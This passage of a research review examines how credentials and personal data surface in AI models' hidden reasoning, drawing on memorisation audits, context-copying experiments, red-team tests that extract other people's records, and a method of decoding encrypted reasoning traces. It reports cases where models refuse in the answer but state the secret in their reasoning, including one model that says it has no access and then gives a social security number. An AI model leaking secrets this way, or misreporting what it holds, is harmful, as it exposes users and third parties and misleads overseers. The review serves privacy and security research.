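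The reasoning about familiar passages tended to sound like someone remembering, while the reasoning about unfamiliar ones contained more words like "Hmm" and "Wait". For Claude, the average difference in the number of such words was about 0.7 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a random trace on a familiar passage would have fewer of these words than a random trace on an unfamiliar one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For GPT-5 mini, which returned only a summary of its reasoning, the difference was less than half as large.

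Hu and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 23.8% over existing methods by comparing whole traces. They first collected traces on texts that most models know by heart, such as proverbs and song lyrics, and on bland openings that could continue in many ways. Software converted each trace into a point in space, and the researchers drew a line from one group to the other. A new trace's position along that line indicated how familiar the passage was to the model.

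Training may not explain all of the difference, because the unfamiliar books were also newer, and recent prose might be harder for a model to continue regardless of training. The prompts for the improved method also encouraged the model to recall whether it had seen the passage before, which a user asking an agent to fix a bug wouldn't do.

A confident tone doesn't show whether a key came from the model's weights or its context, because a model copying a password from a file it has just opened should also sound confident. Tone might be more useful for spotting invented secrets, if models hesitate when they make up a key, but Hu and colleagues tested only passages from books and papers.

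### Facts that survive in the reasoning

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a credential in training data and then searches the model's reasoning for it. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted real API keys by fine-tuning but looked for them in code completions.

The closest experiment that did examine reasoning is *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned a small reasoning model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of those authors, a process known as unlearning. When they applied unlearning only to the final answers, much of the supposedly forgotten information stayed in the reasoning.

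In one example from *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) asked a model after unlearning what had inspired Kalkidan Abera, one of the invented authors, to write about health. The model's reasoning included the title of her book about "leaky gut", but its final answer referred only vaguely to a wish to raise awareness. As with a reasoning-only item, the title was in neither the question nor the answer, and here it could only have come from the weights.

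This experiment still differs considerably from a case where a model leaks a key it saw in public code. Yoon and colleagues trained the model on sample reasoning that stated the facts, so it learned to state them in its reasoning. A key in public code would have appeared in a program instead. The questions also named the author, which gave the model a strong cue.

A model can also leak secrets in its answers, even without full reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced the model to skip or shorten its reasoning, its answers sometimes revealed facts it had seemed to forget. The information was still in the weights, and whether it came out depended on how the researchers ran the model.

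It is difficult to remove such information from the weights without damaging the model. Maccoby and Wang tested a method that alters the weights to remove facts from the reasoning as well, and the model fell into repetition and never finished on at least 95% of questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Their own method leaves the weights unchanged and uses a separate program to check the reasoning sentence by sentence. When the program finds a leak, it cuts the text there and steers the model towards saying that it doesn't know.

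A direct test with credentials looks feasible. Researchers could fine-tune a downloadable reasoning model on code containing random fake keys, keep a second set of keys out of the training data for comparison, and give the model ordinary programming tasks with its reasoning on and off. If the planted keys appeared in the reasoning and the comparison keys didn't, the weights would be the only plausible source.

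Results from fine-tuning a model on planted keys might not apply directly to commercial models. Fine-tuning puts the keys at the very end of training, in a small dataset, while a key in public code is one string among trillions of tokens. This should make the planted keys easier to memorise, so their absence from the reasoning would be strong evidence against the memory explanation. If they did appear, we still wouldn't know how often reasoning reveals keys that a model saw once, early in its training.

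## Audits of real credentials in training data and model output

Researchers can't know that a model saw a real key in training, as they can with a key they planted, so the evidence about real keys comes from audits. Some auditors search training data for credentials that still work. Others have a trained model write code and check whether the keys in it exist anywhere else.

### Working keys in training data

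Truffle Security, which makes a scanner called TruffleHog, has run two very large searches of training data. The scanner looks for strings formatted like known services' keys, then uses each one to send the service a harmless request. According to *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which used TruffleHog to study web pages, a key counts as valid only if the service confirms it.

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, ran the scanner on the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. Leon found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million of the release's 2.67 billion pages, or about one page in a thousand.

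The scan cannot fully support the title. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trains on Common Crawl, but developers usually filter a crawl first, and Leon could not see which pages DeepSeek kept.

Leon found that about 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and that one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. This repetition matters more than the total number of credentials because it makes recall more likely.

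In summer 2026, Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reported 221,303 distinct live credentials, more than 18 times as many as the earlier scan found. Ayrey tried to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face, about 815,000, and roughly 670,000 of the scans finished without errors. Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a live credential, but those included some of the main collections that developers use for training. The Stack, a collection of public code from GitHub, and its copies contained 51,571 live credentials. Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its own open models, contained 28,110 across its versions.

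Ayrey found 44% of the credentials in more than one dataset and 19,380 in at least ten. A model wouldn't necessarily be trained on all these copies. Two of the datasets shared 19,977 keys because they were nearly identical uploads of the same code, and a developer would have little reason to train on both.

Both counts leave out cancelled keys, which a model can memorise as easily as working ones. Leon notes that the scanner found far more strings that looked like secrets but couldn't be verified than live secrets.

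*Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports that GitGuardian, another company that scans for secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from the year before. It is unknown how many of these secrets end up in Claude or GPT models, because their makers don't publish their training data.

Some keys get into training data through chatbots. Somebody pasted a key for Infura, a service for blockchain developers, into ChatGPT. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, captured the conversation, and Ayrey found the key in 1,131 datasets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reviewed 209 coding conversations by hand and found real API secrets in 111 of them.

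If a developer trains a later model on published agent sessions, the model could likewise memorise a key that a user overlooked in a session file. The two explanations for the 64 reasoning-only items would then describe the same leak at different times.

### Copilot and CodeWhisperer in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Huang, Li and colleagues tested whether the popular code assistants GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer would output real credentials. They first released the study as "Do Not Give Away My Secrets" and published it in 2024 as *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*.

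The researchers chose 18 kinds of credential and found 50 public GitHub files containing each kind. They deleted the credential from each file to make 900 prompts, then asked Copilot and CodeWhisperer to fill the gap. Copilot offered up to ten suggestions per prompt and CodeWhisperer one. They then used software to discard strings that had the wrong format, looked too regular, or contained words such as "EXAMPLE".

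The researchers searched GitHub for the remaining strings. A random key is so unlikely to match a real one that they took any match as proof of memorisation. In early 2024 they repeated the test on four more models.

| Model | Plausible keys | Found on GitHub | Share found | Same as the deleted key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% | 103 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% | 11 |
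| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 24% | 11 |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 21% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 444 | 8 | 2% | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 4 | 4% | 3 |

Copilot restored the deleted key for at most 103 of the 900 prompts (11%), even with the rest of the original file and ten attempts. Nearly half of its matches were keys from other files, so a model can write a real key in a place where that key never appeared.

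Only two of the keys are known to have worked. To avoid logging in with strangers' credentials, Huang and colleagues tested only three kinds of key, all meant for trying out payment systems without real money. The two that worked were sample keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payment company. Five of the six models had written one of them, and four had written the other. The researchers found no working key that belonged to a private developer, but they did little testing that could have found one.

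Another audit of Copilot looked for private information more broadly. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, reports that 43 of the audit's prompts, about 8%, produced a leak. The auditors had designed the prompts to bring out private information, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use.

### Newer models

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported getting real keys from three more recent models: GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B. Like any customer, they could see only what the models wrote. They show six keys with the middle characters hidden, five for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's. They found all six on GitHub but, for ethical reasons, didn't check whether any still worked.

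Zhao and colleagues call these examples representative but don't give a success rate for the commercial models. The examples suggest that recent models can still write real keys, but they don't show how often this happens.

People in these audits were trying to extract secrets, unlike a developer fixing a bug. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) measured disclosure in both situations. They used two versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, each with about 7 billion weights. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, so the researchers could search it directly instead of relying on GitHub.

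To test ordinary use, the researchers gave the models standard programming and maths tasks and checked the output for email addresses, phone numbers and keys from the training code. At most 0.05% of the prompts produced any of these on a single attempt. With ten attempts per prompt, the share was 0.54% for the older model and 0.1% for the newer one.

The models disclosed more when the researchers gave them files from the training data with the sensitive value blanked out. The share rose to as much as 0.63% on a single attempt, and 2.41% for the newer model with ten attempts.

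The rates for ordinary tasks may overstate memorisation. The search treated any 11-digit number starting with 1 as a possible phone number, and a model working on a maths problem could write such a number by chance. The overall rates also combine keys with email addresses and phone numbers.

### Keys and passwords that models make up

In the audit by Huang and colleagues, 93% of the plausible keys from Copilot, 86% of those from CodeWhisperer and 98% of those from Gemini matched nothing on GitHub. Some of these may still have been real, because GitHub's search covers only the current version of a project's main branch and would miss a key that the owner had since deleted. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of plausible keys that the tools invented.

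Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their controlled tests by training the models on known keys. They gave the models prompts that closely resembled the training files and kept only output that looked like a key. In the best results, about 24% of the Google keys were real, but only about 2% of the OpenAI keys were. The rest were invented.

The researchers also tried to filter out invented keys by their form, first checking length, format and dictionary words, then adding checks for repetitive characters. In one set of tests, the added checks raised the share of real keys only from 6.2% to 6.9%. The second labeller in the scan of published agent sessions also relied on form, so it probably did little better.

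These rates don't apply to the 11 reasoning-only API keys. The auditors left a blank where a key should go and asked for one, so a model that didn't know the key could do little except invent one. In a normal session, an agent can copy the real key from a file or write an obvious placeholder.

Models also invent passwords, and they tend to repeat them. In *Vibe Password Generation*, published in early 2026, researchers at the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones, including one that came up 18 times. Passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also followed patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's started with the letter v.

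A password of 16 characters picked at random from the set Claude used would have about 98 bits of randomness. Irregular estimated that Claude's had about 27, the equivalent of roughly 134 million equally likely passwords. A computer can try that many in seconds if nothing limits the number of guesses.

The most common password appeared in all ten attempts at the lowest randomness setting, and still appeared in two of ten at the highest setting Claude allows.

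This complicates any test for memorised secrets. A model that favours a particular string may write it as a password in two unrelated sessions, even if the string was never in its training data. A match on GitHub is also weaker evidence than it was in 2023. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of model-written passwords and found dozens of results, so models invented some of the strings there. Nobody seems to have checked whether models repeat invented API keys in the same way. If they do, that could explain some matches like those of Zhao and colleagues.

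An invented password, unlike an invented key, can become a working credential, because an agent setting up a database can choose the password itself. Irregular gives examples of setup files in which coding agents had done this, and a developer who doesn't read the file might never notice. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) points out that agents working on their own will also create accounts.

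### Cleaning the data and filtering the output

Developers can reduce how much a model recalls from its training data by removing duplicates. For the newest version of The Stack, Lozhkov and colleagues at Hugging Face stored identical files only once. They also grouped files that overlapped by an estimated 70% or more and kept one from each group, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. Because this method removes only whole files, a key pasted into a hundred different programs can still appear a hundred times.

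Developers can also remove secrets from the training data. The Hugging Face team used StarPII, a model that finds keys, passwords and personal details, and replaced what it found with placeholders. They warn that some keys may remain. They also offer a much larger raw version of the dataset for teams that want to apply their own filters, and a team that doesn't filter it will train on any secrets it contains.

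Rabin and colleagues could check how well such cleaning had worked by comparing the code used to train two OLMo models. The newer model's code came from a collection whose makers had already filtered it for keys. That code had 65% fewer samples containing keys than the older model's code, although the two sets were about the same size.

The newer model still disclosed sensitive data more often than the older one when the researchers gave it training files with the values blanked out. With ten attempts per prompt, its rate was 29% higher. This may be partly because its training data contained 69% more phone numbers, which apparently nobody had filtered for. But with the most effective type of prompt, the newer model also disclosed keys more often. The comparison shows that a developer can't infer a lower risk of leaks just from the number of keys removed. It doesn't show that cleaning increases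 leaks, because the two models' training data differed in other ways too.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example affects the weights very much. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest it in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. The usual differential privacy guarantee covers one example at a time, so it gives less protection to a key that appears in many files.

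Finally, a provider can filter what the model writes. Copilot has an optional filter that compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub. When Huang and colleagues switched it on, the number of plausible keys fell from 2,702 to 1,396. They concluded that the filter did little against memorised keys, because the share of plausible keys that matched GitHub fell only from about 7% to about 5%. But the number of matches fell by about two thirds, from 200 to roughly 70. A similar filter in CodeWhisperer made no difference.

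Cleaning the training data should reduce recall in both the hidden reasoning and the answer, because the same weights produce both. An output filter protects hidden reasoning only if it checks that text. The providers don't appear to have said whether they filter secrets out of hidden reasoning. If they do, the filters miss a lot, since the scan found 126 credentials in the reasoning of genuine user sessions.

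Providers have a practical reason not to remove credentials from a model's reasoning. An agent setting up a server may need the same password again several steps later, and removing it could break the task. A filter like Copilot's would also work poorly on reasoning, because it looks for matching code around the key, and a model may mention a key in an ordinary sentence.

### From visible output to hidden reasoning

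Huang, Zhao, Rabin and their colleagues searched visible output, so their results apply to reasoning only indirectly. A model that can write a memorised key in a program could also write it in its reasoning. It is harder to infer how often this happens, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower rates than the audits found.

Reasoning might reveal more than answers because developers train chatbots to keep harmful material, including credentials, out of their answers. A model could write a key while planning and then omit it from the reply. On the other hand, most auditors deliberately gave the model text that closely matched its training data. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) cites studies that link such matches to recall, but an ordinary session rarely includes them.

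For that reason, the tests in which Rabin and colleagues gave OLMo ordinary tasks are the best guide to the published agent sessions. The rates are low, but the scan covered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. If 0.05% of the blocks contained a memorised item, there would be about 160 such items. At the newer model's rate of about 0.01% per attempt, there would be about 30.

The actual number of reasoning-only items, 64, lies between these two figures, but probably by coincidence. OLMo is a small model, a block of reasoning differs from a finished program, and the rates include email addresses and phone numbers. Still, the calculation shows that the rarity of unprompted recall isn't enough to rule out the memory explanation.

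Irregular did look at some reasoning and found an invented secret there. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2-Codex for a password, the model wrote one in its reasoning and gave a different one in its answer. If somebody had published that session, a scan could have counted the first password as a reasoning-only item, even though nobody had used it or deleted it from the conversation.

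## Experiments and records showing secrets carried over from the session

Models rarely reproduce a memorised secret unless someone tries to extract it, but they routinely copy secrets from their context. This copying is also easier to test, because researchers can make up a secret, put it in the context and search the reasoning for it without guessing what was in the training data.

### Models told to use placeholders

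*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested models as personal assistants. The researchers used an OpenAI model to write profiles of 20 fictional people with 26 details each, including phone numbers, social security numbers and medications. The assistant received a whole profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a request to share one of the details. With eight kinds of task, this made 20 × 26 × 8 = 4,160 prompts.

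The instructions allowed the assistant to use placeholders in its reasoning, such as the word "age" in angle brackets instead of the person's actual age. They also called it "of paramount importance" not to leak unnecessary details in the reasoning or the answer.

The eight reasoning models rarely used the placeholders and often wrote real details instead. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, and the other seven did in about 1% or less. Real details appeared in 19% of one model's traces, 78% of another's, and close to half of the traces from each of the other six. The count included only details that exactly matched the profile, so it excluded invented ones.

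These figures probably overstate how often the models disobeyed. The prompt allowed placeholders but did not strictly require them, and it forbade only details the task did not need. The experiment is better evidence of how readily models copy than of how often they disobey.

To find out why reasoning traces contain private details, Green and colleagues read 100 traces that did. In about three quarters of them, the model stated the detail ("The user's age is 34") before considering whether to share it. Mentioning a kind of information, such as age, can therefore be enough to make a model write out the value.

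When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of reasoning traces with private details rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became about 10 points more discreet. A discreet answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning contains no private details.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Asking for written reasoning raised the average leak rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts asked for the private data outright and the count covered answers as well as reasoning. With written reasoning, names, job titles and similar details leaked 98% of the time, compared with 55% for payment card and social security numbers. Models may also leak passwords and keys less often, but the experiment did not include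 them.

Training can reduce the copying. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) taught six small models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it as a bulleted plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein. Although the training examples had nothing to do with privacy, the models' scores for keeping secrets rose by an average of about 22 points on two tests, and by 52 points in the best case. Some of the models became worse at their tasks. How much a commercial model copies could therefore depend on how its developer trained it, and could change from one version to the next.

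### Secrets in the system instructions

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (August 2025), Sam, Robey and colleagues tested models on 500 generated scenarios. In each scenario, the system instructions contained a secret and a password, and told the model to reveal the secret only to a user who gave the password. The researchers then searched the output for exact copies of both.

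In one scenario, the secret was the title of a campfire story. The user asked for the title and admitted they had forgotten the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, but its reasoning stated both the title and the password, "EnchantedEvening".

In the basic test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to users without the password never contained either string, but its reasoning often contained the password. Sam and colleagues saw only Google's summary of that reasoning, so even a summary can reveal a secret.

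The passwords in this test were short and readable, so they were easier to copy than a random 40-character key. But searching for exact copies would have missed any password the model got slightly wrong.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a reasoning-only item. The models played assistants for organisations such as a hospital, an insurer and a tax office. Their system instructions contained records of three fictional people, with details such as a birth date, a social security number, a bank account number and a diagnosis. The models were supposed to give each record only to the person it described.

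The logged-in user then sent 630 requests to try to get somebody else's record. In some, the user asked directly. In others, the user gave a wrong number and asked the model to correct it, or asked for a translation or a summary. The table gives the percentage of complete replies that leaked. A reply is complete if the model finished its reasoning within the length limit.

| Model | Leak only in the reasoning | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the reasoning, when told not to repeat personal data there |
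|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Apertus 8B | 7% | 79% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 75% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 51% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 23% | 30% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 0% | 50% |

Olmo 3.1 32B almost never leaked a record in its answers, but about half of its replies had one in the reasoning. Only 7% of Apertus 8B's replies had a record in the reasoning alone, because the model leaked records in so many of its answers that few other replies were left. In published sessions, too, the share of items that appear only in the reasoning depends on what is in the visible text as well as on what the model copies.

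Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant improvement for any of them.

How often the models copied records also depended on the question. When the user asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person had a certain diagnosis, between 36% and 87% of replies included the record in the reasoning but not in the answer. When the user asked about something unrelated, such as opening hours or the deadline for a form, six of the seven models tested wrote out somebody else's record in at most 7% of replies. Olmo 3 7B did so in 32% of replies about the deadline. A coding agent with a key in its context is usually working on something unrelated to the key, so these lower rates may better indicate how often it would copy the key.

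As a check, Otroshi Shahreza repeated the direct requests and the requests for corrections with no records in the context, and none of the seven models produced any of them. This was expected, since the numbers were random, but it also shows that the search produced no false positives.

Green and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, and Otroshi Shahreza all put made-up secrets in the context, so recall from training cannot explain the leaks. The studies show that copying from the context is common, but they cannot show that it accounts for the 64 items in published sessions, which came from Claude and GPT models working on real projects.

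### When the secret survives only in the reasoning

In most of these tests, the original text was still in the context when the model wrote its reply. Otroshi Shahreza also tested residual secrets, which remain after the original text is gone.

First, a user asked for another person's record, and the model refused but wrote the record in its reasoning. The record was then removed from the system instructions, leaving the only copy in the earlier reasoning, which stayed in the conversation. Finally, the user said the model had already looked up the record and asked what it had found.

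Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. Four other models never did so in a combined 291 conversations. In one of its 8 failures, Olmo wrote that it had no access to the patient's data and then gave the patient's social security number.

The low rates are somewhat reassuring for a person who removes a secret and continues the same session, since most of these models did not bring it back. But if the session is published, anyone who can decode the reasoning can read the secret recorded there, whether or not the model would repeat it.

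### How a clean-up request makes the model list the secrets

The researchers who scanned published sessions noticed that requests to clean up a session often led the agent to restate the secrets in it. Such a request can create a residual secret as follows:

1. An agent opens a settings file while fixing a bug. The file contains an API key, which enters the context.
2. The developer decides to publish the work and asks the agent to remove anything sensitive, without saying what that is.
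3. The model has to work out which strings to remove. It goes back over the session and lists them in its reasoning, perhaps with the file or message where each one appears.
4. The model makes the changes and tells the developer that it has removed the credentials. It doesn't repeat them in the reply.
5. The provider encrypts the reasoning, and the developer's program saves it in the session file.
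6. The developer runs a cleaning tool on the session file. The tool blanks out the key wherever it appears in readable text, but it can't see inside the encrypted block.

The key now appears only in the model's reasoning. The model might never have mentioned it there if the developer hadn't asked for the clean-up. The request can also lead the model to gather secrets from across a long session into a single block.

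The model could avoid this by writing "the key on line 12" instead of the key itself. But the models that Green and colleagues tested rarely used placeholders, even when the prompt offered them. An editing tool may also need the exact string to find and replace it. In that case, the key also appears in the visible record of the edit, where the cleaning tool might catch it.

The scan found such a session, in which GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys to remove before a project went onto GitHub. In another session, a user had pasted a key into the chat. According to the researchers' reconstruction of its reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted the key and then wrote, "I should NOT repeat the key in my response." If the user later deleted the message containing the key, the only copy left in the file would be in the reasoning.

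These two examples show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is. The researchers didn't count the sessions with a clean-up request or say whether the keys in these examples were still in the visible text.

Models also give away deleted material in text meant for other people. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who asked a model to remove a password from some code the user planned to share. The model removed it, then identified the removed password in a comment. In WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, 36.8% of replies to requests to remove something mentioned the removal, although most such mentions needn't reveal what was removed.

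In a controlled test with six models, Zhang and colleagues found that models were more careful with credentials. About 53% of the replies mentioned that something was missing, but only 1.4% identified the credential. Only six of the 200 test items were credentials, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

If models are careful in their replies but not in their reasoning, clean-up requests should produce items that appear only in the reasoning. This is an inference from separate studies, since Zhang and colleagues didn't examine hidden reasoning.

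### Benchmark runs with an invented customer

Most of the evidence on copying comes from open models, because the makers of Claude and GPT hide the raw reasoning. Until the providers fixed the flaw in their systems, the researchers who ran the scan could also test commercial models on sessions where they knew the source of the personal details.

The researchers used public runs of *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do everyday errands on live websites. A program intercepts the final request, so the agent doesn't book the flight or place the order. The agent receives the personal details of an invented customer, Alex Green, to fill in forms. They decoded the reasoning from 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, and looked for those details.

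GPT-5.5's decoded reasoning contained the customer's name, street address and email address, but never the password or session token. Opus 4.7's decoded reasoning contained the email address and a password or token. This difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at keeping secrets out of its reasoning. The researchers point out that the two models' original reasoning may not have contained the same details, so a missing detail could mean that the model never wrote it or that the decoding failed.

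The runs are good evidence that commercial models copy personal details from their context into their reasoning. They also support the decoding method, since a decoder that was inventing plausible text would be very unlikely to produce this customer's address. However, the researchers report only whether each detail was copied correctly in at least one of the 75 runs, so the results don't give an error rate for long keys.

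The runs also don't show secrets that were missing from the visible conversation, because an agent filling in a form normally types the same details into the page, where a reader of the session can see them.

The benchmark supplied the customer's details at the start of every run, so there seems to be no need to attribute them to training. But the file with those details is public, so a model could in principle have learned them in training as well. A future model might well have Alex Green's address in its weights, and then even in this case it would be less certain that the address came from the benchmark.

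### Text that the session record does not show

When a secret is in hidden context, the model receives it during the session, but it never appears in the visible conversation. This makes it different both from a secret that was deleted from the conversation and from one the model memorised in its weights.

The experiments with system instructions show how a secret can be in the session but missing from the visible conversation. If somebody published the conversation about the campfire story without the system instructions, a reader would see a user who had forgotten a password and a model that refused to help. If the reader then decoded the reasoning and found "EnchantedEvening", the model would seem to have produced the password from nowhere.

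Hidden context can also include documents a program fetches in the background, project notes it loads at the start, and memory files. How much of this is saved in the session file depends on the program.

A memory file is also the most likely source of the database address that Claude Opus 4.7 gave "per memory" in one recovered session. The model then decided to check the address against the code, which would make sense if the address came from an old note. This is an inference, because the published passage includes only the model's reasoning, not the text it had received. "Memory" could also refer to an earlier message in the same session, or to a summary the program made when the conversation grew too long.

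A developer who finds a secret from a memory file in a published session can delete the session, but the program may load the same file into a new session the next day. The model could then copy the secret into its new reasoning.

### Details that the model worked out

A model can also infer personal details that are not in the visible text. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact who recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. Together these suggest that the user is looking for a new job, which is not written in any of them.

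Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks in which a sensitive conclusion could be drawn only by combining two or more tool results. In four models with reasoning switched on, the conclusion appeared in an average of 82.4% of the reasoning traces. It usually appeared in the answer too, but in some cases it appeared only in the reasoning.

Models could have inferred some of the 13 personal details that the scan found only in the reasoning. For example, a model can infer a person's email address from their name and their company's address format. Inference can't explain the API keys, because they are random.

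### Residual and memorised secrets compared

In these experiments, the share of replies in which a model copied a secret into its reasoning was often in the tens of per cent. When Rabin and colleagues gave OLMo models ordinary tasks, at most 0.05% of prompts led a model to produce a possible secret from its training data on a single attempt. The comparison is uneven because the copying experiments always put a secret in the context, and many real sessions contain none.

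For a secret to be residual, somebody must also have removed its visible copy. In the genuine user sessions, the reasoning contained 126 credentials, 16 of which had no visible copy. If removal explains all 16, people removed about one in eight of the credentials from the visible text. That seems plausible for files that people were about to publish, though nobody has checked whether they removed any credentials.

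The table compares a residual secret with a memorised one. A secret from hidden context is mostly like a residual one, but its owner must also delete the original, such as the note in the memory file.

| | Residual secret | Memorised secret |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The encrypted reasoning in one session's file, and every copy of that file | The model's weights, and so every copy of the model |
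| Likely owner | The person who ran the session, or somebody whose data they were handling | Somebody whose data was in the training set, usually a stranger to the user |
| Who can retrieve it | Anyone who has the file and a way to decode the reasoning. The providers have closed the route that the researchers used | In principle, anyone who can use the model, with the right prompt and enough attempts |
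| Date limits | It must have existed by the time of the session, and can be newer than the training cutoff | It must have existed before the training cutoff, and may be years old |
| What deletes it | Removing the reasoning blocks that contain it from every copy of the file | Retraining the model without it, or withdrawing every copy of the model. Attempts to make a model forget can leave the secret in its reasoning |

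## How to tell where a particular secret came from

Suppose somebody decodes the reasoning in a published session and finds a Google API key that a search of the visible conversation doesn't turn up. The developer who ran the session can usually find out where the key came from, because they may still have the unedited session, the memory files and the account that issued the key. An outsider with only the published file can only estimate which source is most likely.

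The string may not be a secret. In an example from *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model exactly reproduces a long, random-looking string that is a public fingerprint, which browsers use to check that nobody has altered a script. The labelling instructions in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* count 40 hexadecimal characters as a possible key but exclude commit hashes, which identify versions of a program's code and usually have the same form.

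### Why an exact match is not a lucky guess

Most of the tests below look for the key somewhere else, so they only work if a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the same labelling instructions, a Google key is a fixed prefix followed by 35 characters. If each character is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the key carries 35 × 6 = 210 bits.

There are about 1.6 × 10⁶³ possible Google keys. Even if Google had issued a billion billion keys and models had made a billion billion random guesses, the expected number of matches would be about 6 × 10⁻²⁸. So if a key in a reasoning trace matches a real one, the model almost certainly had it in its context or its training data.

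Invented keys are often less random than they look. Irregular shows a program in which a coding agent wrote a default API key beginning "sk-metrics-". The 24 characters after the prefix alternate between digits and letters, starting with a digit. Random hexadecimal characters would do this about once in 36 million tries. Such a pattern suggests that a model made the key up, but an invented key may not have one. An invented key won't work for a service that somebody else runs, but this one could work because the program checks incoming requests against it.

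### Searching the original session and the hidden context

The best test is to search the unedited session for the key. If the key appears before the reasoning, in a message or tool result that the published copy leaves out, the model had it in its context and there is little need for another explanation. The order matters because a model can also write a key in its reasoning first and put it in a file later. If the key doesn't appear before the reasoning, deleted text is unlikely to be the source, unless the saved session was already incomplete.

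An outsider can look for redaction markers. A marker right after "GOOGLE_API_KEY=" makes it much more likely that the key in the reasoning was deleted from the conversation, although the marker may have replaced a different key. A lack of markers is only weak evidence against deletion, because people can delete whole messages.

The developer should also search the memory files, project notes and system instructions that the program loaded. If the key appears in one of them, the model could have copied it from there. But the agent may have saved the note after the session, so the developer should check its date. If the key doesn't appear, that rules out only the files the developer can read, and the application's maker may keep its system instructions private.

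The words around the key can suggest where to look for its source. In the traces the scan's researchers published, GPT-5 Codex introduced some database passwords with "We know previous values", and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed two credentials to a script it had been examining. These remarks don't prove where a secret came from, because a model can be wrong about where it got something.

### Looking for a near match

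An exact search misses a key with a copying error. A better method is to remove the prefix, split the rest into overlapping pieces of eight characters, and search for each piece. If one of the 35 characters is wrong, at least 17 correct characters in a row remain, so some of the pieces will match. This also finds many keys that are split across two lines in the visible text.

A near match is hardly more likely to be a coincidence than an exact one. Only 1 + 35 × 63 = 2,206 strings differ from a given key in at most one character, so the chance of guessing one of them is about 1 in 2¹⁹⁹. If the visible text contains such a string, it is almost certainly a version of the same key.

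Recent evidence suggests that models rarely miscopy random strings. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy random strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, and the models did so almost flawlessly. If they had gotten two letters in a thousand wrong, they would have copied a 3,000-letter string correctly only about once in 400 attempts.

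This makes copying errors a less likely explanation for the 11 API keys that the scan found only in the reasoning. It doesn't rule them out, because the models in this experiment could read the text they were copying, whereas the scan had to reconstruct encrypted reasoning. Guo and colleagues also didn't test a Claude model.

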